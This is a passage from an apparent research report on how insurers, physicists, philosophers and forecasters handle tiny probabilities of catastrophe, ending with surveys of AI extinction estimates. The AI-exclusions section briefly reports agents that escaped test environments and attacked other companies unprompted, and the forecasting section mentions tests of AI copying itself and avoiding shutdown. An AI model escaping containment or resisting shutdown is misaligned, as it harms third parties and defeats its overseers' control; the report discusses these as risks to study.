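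Even a 1-in-200-year loss may be too rare to quantify. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that insurers typically have about 15 years of archived data, which gives them only a 7% chance of having seen such an event. Actuaries therefore fit a curve to ordinary years and extend it, but Frezal thinks ordinary years carry almost no information about extraordinary ones. For example, the same 15 years of data are compatible with two outcomes of a 50% fall in share prices: it might start a panic that takes the market down by 80%, or it might lead the authorities to suspend trading and pump in money, so that prices hardly fall any further.

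Mantel and Bryan had the same trouble with tumours at low doses, and expert judgement does not reliably solve it. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

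Frezal concludes that European insurance regulation rests on conventions rather than measurement. That seems right, but a convention can still be useful. With thousands of insurers, supervisors can check whether the yearly failure rate is anywhere near 0.5%, though they can't test the model this way against a shock that hits every insurer at once.

### The 10-10 rule and the "remote" loss

Insurers pass some of their risks on to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Reinsurance can strengthen an insurer's reported accounts, so insurers may be tempted to sign contracts that look like reinsurance but leave the reinsurer with little or no risk. FAS 113, a US accounting standard in force since 1993, is meant to prevent this. A contract counts as reinsurance if the reinsurer takes on substantially all of the underlying risk, or if the reinsurer takes on significant risk and it is "reasonably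 possible" that it will make a significant loss.

The standard contains no numbers. A committee of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a US professional body, reported in *Considerations in Risk Transfer Testing* (2002) that common practice had gradually settled on a 10% chance of a loss equal to 10% of the premium. The industry calls this the 10-10 rule.

It works badly for rare disasters. A working party of the same society (2006), in *Risk Transfer Testing of Reinsurance Contracts*, applied it to a simplified contract covering natural catastrophes:

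| Chance in a year | Claims, relative to the premium |
|---|---|
| 67% | None |
| 20% | Half the premium |
| 10% | Equal to the premium |
| 3% | Ten times the premium |

The reinsurer loses money only in the worst 3% of years, so the contract fails the test, although accountants, regulators and insurers all agree that contracts like it are risky. Some companies passed the test with contracts engineered to have exactly a 10% chance of a 10% loss and almost no chance of anything worse.

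The working party proposed multiplying the chance of a loss by its average size and requiring a result of at least 1%. The engineered contract, which passes the 10-10 rule, has a 10% chance of a 10% loss, so it scores exactly 1% and just passes this test too. The catastrophe contract, which fails the 10-10 rule, scores about 24%, because the reinsurer has a 3% chance of losing eight times the premium. In that case the reinsurer pays out ten times the premium, but it keeps the original premium and collects another of the same size when the insurer renews the cover.

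A better formula still needs a model of the losses, and the working party gave an example of how a carelessly built model can hide them. It fitted a standard curve to five years of results for a group of policies, adjusted for later price rises. The curve put the 1-in-10 loss at about 2% of the premium. Yet at the old prices, the reinsurer would have lost more than 10% in one of those years and lost money over all five.

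US accountants use "reasonably possible" as part of a wider scale for uncertain losses, such as those from a pending lawsuit. A company must deduct a "probable" loss from its profits if it can estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note. It can usually leave out a "remote" loss. The standard defines "remote" as a slight chance, without giving a number.

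Under FAS 113, an outcome is reasonably possible if it is more than remote, which might well include the 3% chance in the catastrophe contract. In practice, accountants came to treat a 10% chance as the minimum. *Risk Transfer Testing of Reinsurance Contracts* argues that the minimum should depend on the kind of risk, since any fixed percentage will exclude events that are rare by nature. In 2008, the board that writes US accounting standards proposed that companies disclose certain remote losses if they could be severe. Companies objected, and the board eventually dropped the idea.

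### Nuclear accidents

When US companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers could together offer only $60 million of liability cover per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government added $500 million of cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the resulting $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage. Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary home and business policies, so families living near a plant could not claim on their own insurance.

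The amounts have since grown, but the layers remain. Each US plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to take any further action it finds necessary.

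Japan has no such cap on liability, but a company can pay only what it has. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government estimated the cost at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion), including dismantling the reactors. The plant's owner could not have paid this, so the state financed the compensation and took control of the company.

Supporters of the American cap on nuclear liability argue that nobody would have built the plants without it. But the cap weakens the industry's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. A safety measure that cut an accident's damage from $200 billion to $20 billion would save the public $180 billion and the industry nothing, because the industry's liability would stop at about $16 billion in both cases.

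### Silent cyber

Insurers excluded nuclear losses before there had been a serious commercial accident, but they recognized the risk from hacking only after they had sold policies that covered it. Lyons (2026) recalls in *Arising Out of AI?* that about twenty years ago, insurers realized that standard property and liability policies covered losses from hacking and data breaches because nothing in the wording excluded them. The industry used the term "silent cyber" for this coverage, which insurers had not chosen to provide or charged for.

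The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, showed how large such a loss could be. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers replied that the policies excluded acts of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last of the insurers settled in 2024. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

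Many insurers excluded cyber losses from general policies and sold specialist cover instead. Companies can use it to insure against ransomware, but usually not against an attack that brings down the whole economy. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its members to exclude, even from specialist cover, state-backed attacks severe enough to cripple a country's ability to function.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

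Insurers are now going through the same process with AI, and Lyons thinks it is happening faster. They worry most about many similar claims arriving at once. A factory worker who misses a defect may let one bad product through, but a badly calibrated AI inspection system can pass an entire production run, and the insurer may then face thousands of identical claims with very little history to price them from.

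In late 2025 three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some liability policies. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose standard wordings most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for tools to deal with the risk. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, meaning any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A narrower version leaves bodily injury and property damage covered.

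Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering any use or development of AI, and even a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

These exclusions depend on what caused a loss and specify no probability or amount of damage. Causation is hard to establish for a technology that people use for almost everything. If an engineer consults a chatbot while designing a ladder and the ladder collapses, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, an executive at the insurance broker Marsh says it will be impossible to separate AI from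 the other causes of many losses. Marsh arranges cover for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow, but the difficulty is real. As of July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to interpret the new wordings.

The evidence suggests that the exclusions reflect more ordinary worries than catastrophe. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher which found that AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, with patents, copyright and privacy among the main subjects. One of the people who wrote Verisk's exclusions defends them, arguing that underwriters who couldn't exclude an unfamiliar risk might refuse to insure the customer at all.

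Insurers have also begun to consider losses caused by rogue AI agents. Saini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies without instruction, and that experts are unsure how existing policy definitions apply to them. Marsh's chief executive says there have been very few claims so far and that the industry still needs to understand how the risks accumulate.

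By late 2026 insurers had not agreed on an approach to AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies still do not mention AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI, as saying that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Some British insurers are instead promising AI cover explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

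A small market in AI insurance has developed alongside the exclusions. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, introduced a policy for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. It might cover a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer can test the system before selling the policy, agree on a baseline and limit the payout. These policies work because the failures are measurable and the losses affordable, so they provide little evidence about catastrophic risks.

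### Customers who ignore rare losses

A market price also depends on what buyers want, and buyers may neglect remote losses too. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Under standard economic theory, they should do the opposite. A 1 in 2 chance of losing $20 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 both cost $10 on average, but most people can absorb a $20 loss and might struggle to recover from a $10,000 one.

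Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna, traces the experiments to Kunreuther's finding that people were reluctant to insure against natural hazards. According to Slovic and colleagues, Kunreuther's team had interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them uninsured, and another 1,000 in earthquake areas.

They considered two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some personal threshold, however large the loss. This would resemble the de minimis rule, except that people would set their own threshold without the FDA's calculation. Alternatively, each extra dollar of loss may hurt people less than the one before, so they would rather risk a large loss than pay a certain small one.

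The result, which came from imaginary choices, has not held up in every experiment. When later experimenters made people risk money they had earned in a quiz, and kept the average loss and the insurer's margin constant, people bought *more* insurance against the rarer losses. That weakens the idea that people ignore low probabilities. It doesn't explain why the homeowners were uninsured, but they may have had other reasons, such as expecting government help after a flood. In either case, a lack of demand for catastrophe cover is poor evidence that the catastrophe is unlikely.

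### Could insurers set the bar for AI?

A government could require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers work out how dangerous each developer is. Insurers could charge careless developers more, insist on tests or refuse cover. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, unlike most people who publish estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on guesses, and a premium might seem a firmer basis.

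But a premium covers only what the insurer would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $50 million, the catastrophe adds only $50,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims. It would add the same amount if the damage were $100 million. If ordinary lawsuits have a 5% chance each year of using up the whole policy, they add $2.5 million, fifty times as much. An outsider could not tell from the premium how much of it reflects the catastrophe.

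Raising the policy limit helps only until the limit reaches what the insurer can pay. An insurer with $10 billion has an expected loss from the catastrophe of at most $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected damage. The victims or the government bear the other 99%. Solvency II would not necessarily close the gap, because a 1-in-1,000 loss lies beyond its 1-in-200 cut-off. An insurer that sold only cover against this catastrophe would have no claims in 99.9% of years, so its value at risk at the 99.5% level would be zero. For human extinction, the premium does not measure the risk, since nobody would be left to claim.

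A high premium or a refusal to insure is also hard to interpret. Insurers charge more when they have little data, so a premium may be high because a model is dangerous or because nobody knows how dangerous it is.

Insurers may be more useful for smaller failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records or breaks into another company's computers. These could become common enough to price, and a run of claims against one developer might give early warning of worse failures. For the largest losses, a government could make developers buy much more cover than they would choose. It would then have to decide how much, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957, and insurers would price risks only up to the limit it set.

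## Physics: small probabilities of ending the world

Physicists have twice had to judge whether a project might end the world. In the 1940s, some of them feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and around the year 2000, members of the public asked whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Both times, the physicists who assessed the risk worked on the project or for its sponsors, and they had no agreed limit on how much risk was acceptable.

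### Igniting the atmosphere

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which would heat the surrounding air and spread across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller.

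Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air for this to matter. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

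It gave no figure for the risk. The well-known figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The evidence for this is thin. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation held long after the war, and no known calculation produces such a number. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist who had asked Bethe about it, thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck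 in public. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

The three-in-a-million figure is almost no evidence of how great the danger was, though it may show how much risk Compton thought he could accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which suggests he would accept no such risk at all. Some writers on AI have nevertheless named proposed limits after him.

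Bethe's certainty also seems to have grown with time. Soon after the war, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but when they tested it they were relying on a theoretical argument with little experimental support.

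### The colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, traces the public alarm to a letter in *Scientific American* asking whether the machine could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might conceivably produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei and might grow until it had consumed the Earth, though Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible".

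Neither of the two groups that studied the danger was entirely disinterested. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review it. Three theorists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper. CERN was planning similar collisions, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have worked to CERN's advantage.

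The Brookhaven group relied mainly on theory. A catastrophe would require that strange matter be stable, that small lumps of it (strangelets) survive, that they be negatively charged, and that the collisions produce them. The group considered each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, also checks the theory against evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. How much this proves depends on which of those impacts are similar enough to RHIC's collisions. The table's last column multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive.

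| Impacts on the Moon treated as comparable | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Up to 6 billion |

The Brookhaven group took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. All the figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero.

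In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed and probably break up, while one made in a collider might be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and eventually destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare. From this they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 1 in 500 million per year, and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years.

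That conclusion doesn't follow, because at a risk of 1 in 500 million per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 500 million years is 63%. The bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before they can reach a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described several such loopholes, though none weakened the theoretical case for safety.

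### How improbable is improbable enough?

Kent's larger complaint was that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened the bound tenfold and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) says he understood that the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again.

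Kent suggested judging the bounds by expected deaths. The CERN theorists' bound for ten years of running was 1 in 50 million, which corresponds to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if society is averse to risk. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who thinks the size of a disaster matters will find it hard to avoid some multiplication of this kind.

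It is difficult to turn this into a specific limit. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed group below one in a million per year, and Kent estimated that such accidents would typically kill about five people. Scaling this up to the whole population, he concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe should be far below 10<sup>-15</sup> per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations as well, he put the figure at 10<sup>-22</sup>.

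The British rule limits each exposed person's risk, so it would permit a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everybody dies. Kent's limit is a billion times stricter because he treats the same rule as a limit on expected deaths. So the rule can't settle the matter until someone decides whether to count individuals' risks or total deaths.

Officials at both laboratories had discussed another standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth perhaps once in a billion years, and on this view an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than that. Kent disagreed, arguing that the fact that everyone dies of something does not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 bystanders a year. He was more sympathetic to the objection that he had ignored the benefits of research. He replied that the benefits might justify some risk, but then the laboratories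 should argue that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. In a 2004 book, the judge Richard Posner weighed the costs against the benefits and concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

CERN faced the same questions over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2008 its management commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of them in its own theory division. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave neither a probability nor an acceptable limit. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, said in a talk that year that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity" to close the laboratory. A reviewer who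 believed this had a strong reason not to find a danger, though the arguments were public and other physicists could check them.

Both colliders have since run for years without disaster, as one would expect whether the risk was zero or 1 in 100,000.

### When the calculation may be wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. With a number that small, a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than the event itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this implies. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. To get the overall probability, one has to add the cases in which the argument is flawed:

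P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A more precise calculation would hardly change this, because even a calculated risk of zero would leave the total at 1 in a million.

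A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In 1954, nuclear weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The argument in the CERN theorists' paper on strangelets needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

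Unknown errors could mean that a risk reported as 1 in a billion is really lower, but only by 1 in a billion at most, whereas it could be higher by far more than that. Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the reported figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

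The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit is the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and if that chance were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the correction would be negligible. The collider reviews, for example, treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. This was a flaw, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for it in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reviews' conclusion held up.

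The practical lesson is to look for several independent arguments. Physicists expect any tiny black hole made at the LHC to evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, the black hole should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and consumed it long ago. If that argument also fails, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure is probably higher.

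### Ignoring small probabilities

Even after such corrections, a risk may be so small that acting on it seems foolish. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a large enough outcome can justify acting however unlikely it is. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. When Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger offers more. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, a promise of ten trillion happy days is worth ten happy days on average, and Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet.

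*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to precaution, that a rule that takes tiny probabilities seriously might forbid almost anything if someone imagines a big enough disaster. It adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues partly answer the objection for tiny probabilities. Dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism either way, the two possibilities cancel out. The strangelet fear differed because it at least had a mechanism.

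Some philosophers think we can ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. Nicholas Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that choosing is a practical activity, and that no practical activity demands infinite precision. He concluded that in any decision, a rational person may ignore outcomes below some probability. Bradley Monton went further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, because otherwise a person could spend everything on long shots and die poor.

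Neither argument settles where to put the cut-off. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that men of that age ignored. By that standard, we could ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

Any cut-off also makes small differences in probability matter far too much. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. Someone who ignores probabilities under one in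 a million would make the first 13,808 exchanges, then regard the next ticket as worthless, although it is almost as likely to work as the last one and offers ten times as many years.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must either accept absurd long shots, sometimes refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is a problem for expected value too, and a cut-off only replaces one odd result with another.

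Petra Kosonen raises a further problem in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*. People who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million, and prefers a 1.5-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives to saving one life for certain. They hold that gamble, but it will go ahead only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, its overall chance of success is 0.75 in a million, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to swap it for saving the single life, also only if the coin lands heads. If it does, they pay again to swap back. They could avoid this by planning ahead, but then they would sometimes have to act on chances below their own cut-off.

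### Cutting a risk into parts

The colliders also illustrate a more practical objection to cut-offs. RHIC's reviewers expected about 200 billion collisions over the machine's life. If RHIC had had a 10% chance of destroying the Earth in that time, the chance in any one collision would have been only about 1 in 2 trillion. Someone who applied almost any of the cut-offs in this report to each collision separately would have allowed them all.

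The obvious remedy is to judge the whole ten-year programme at once, as the reviewers did. A rule can also add together all equally bad outcomes before applying the cut-off, so that people can't divide a single outcome into "the Earth ends on Monday", "the Earth ends on Tuesday" and so on. But other colliders and other kinds of experiment will follow, and their risks add up just as those of many carcinogens do.

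Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson take this as a reason to reject such cut-offs altogether in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). If people apply the cut-off to one risk at a time, they may ignore a series of risks that together make somebody's death practically certain. If they apply it to the total risk, they have to know about all the other risks, and ordinary decision-makers don't.

This seems to be a decisive objection to the cut-off as a principle of rational choice, but a weaker one to its use by a regulator with limited staff. A regulator can set a limit on total risk for a stated period and divide it among projects, as the US authorities did when they replaced separate limits for three rocket-launch hazards with one. Brookhaven and CERN each reviewed its own machine, with no common limit to count the risk against.

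## Forecasters: estimates of AI catastrophe and proposed limits

Kent complained that physicists had estimated the chance of a collider catastrophe without asking how large a chance would be acceptable. Similarly, forecasters have published many estimates of how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, but they have seldom proposed a limit on that probability. Estimates and limits are easy to confuse because both are percentages. An estimate is a claim about the world that events may eventually prove wrong, but setting a limit means deciding how much risk to tolerate, which forecasting skill cannot settle.

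### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Most of those predictions were about politics and economics, no more than about two years ahead.

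The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. But nobody can collect a prize for having correctly predicted human extinction, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
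|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

"Extinction" here included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, and some teams thought even that would be very hard to bring about. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. People with higher estimates expected companies to give AI control of critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity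 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

Individual forecasts range very widely around the medians. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th percentile of the tournament's forecasts for extinction caused by AI was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%.

The form of the question can matter even more. The organisers separately asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. An institute employee guessed that the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views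 and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Hardly any of the forecasters changed their estimates after months of discussion, even with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and felt freer to do so on questions whose answers would not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

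The experts may have been an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The organisers also found that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This gives little reason to trust the lower estimates, because the superforecasters did better only by being good at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

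In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "skeptics", most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%, which is the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

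Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought that a more intelligent species tends to wipe out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

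The participants also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and might settle the dispute. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Some of the skeptics nevertheless thought the risk they had estimated was too high to accept. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The organisers had asked for probabilities, but these asides were about how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, when the organisers of the earlier tournament asked superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, the superforecasters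 gave AI the largest share.

### How the forecasts have scored

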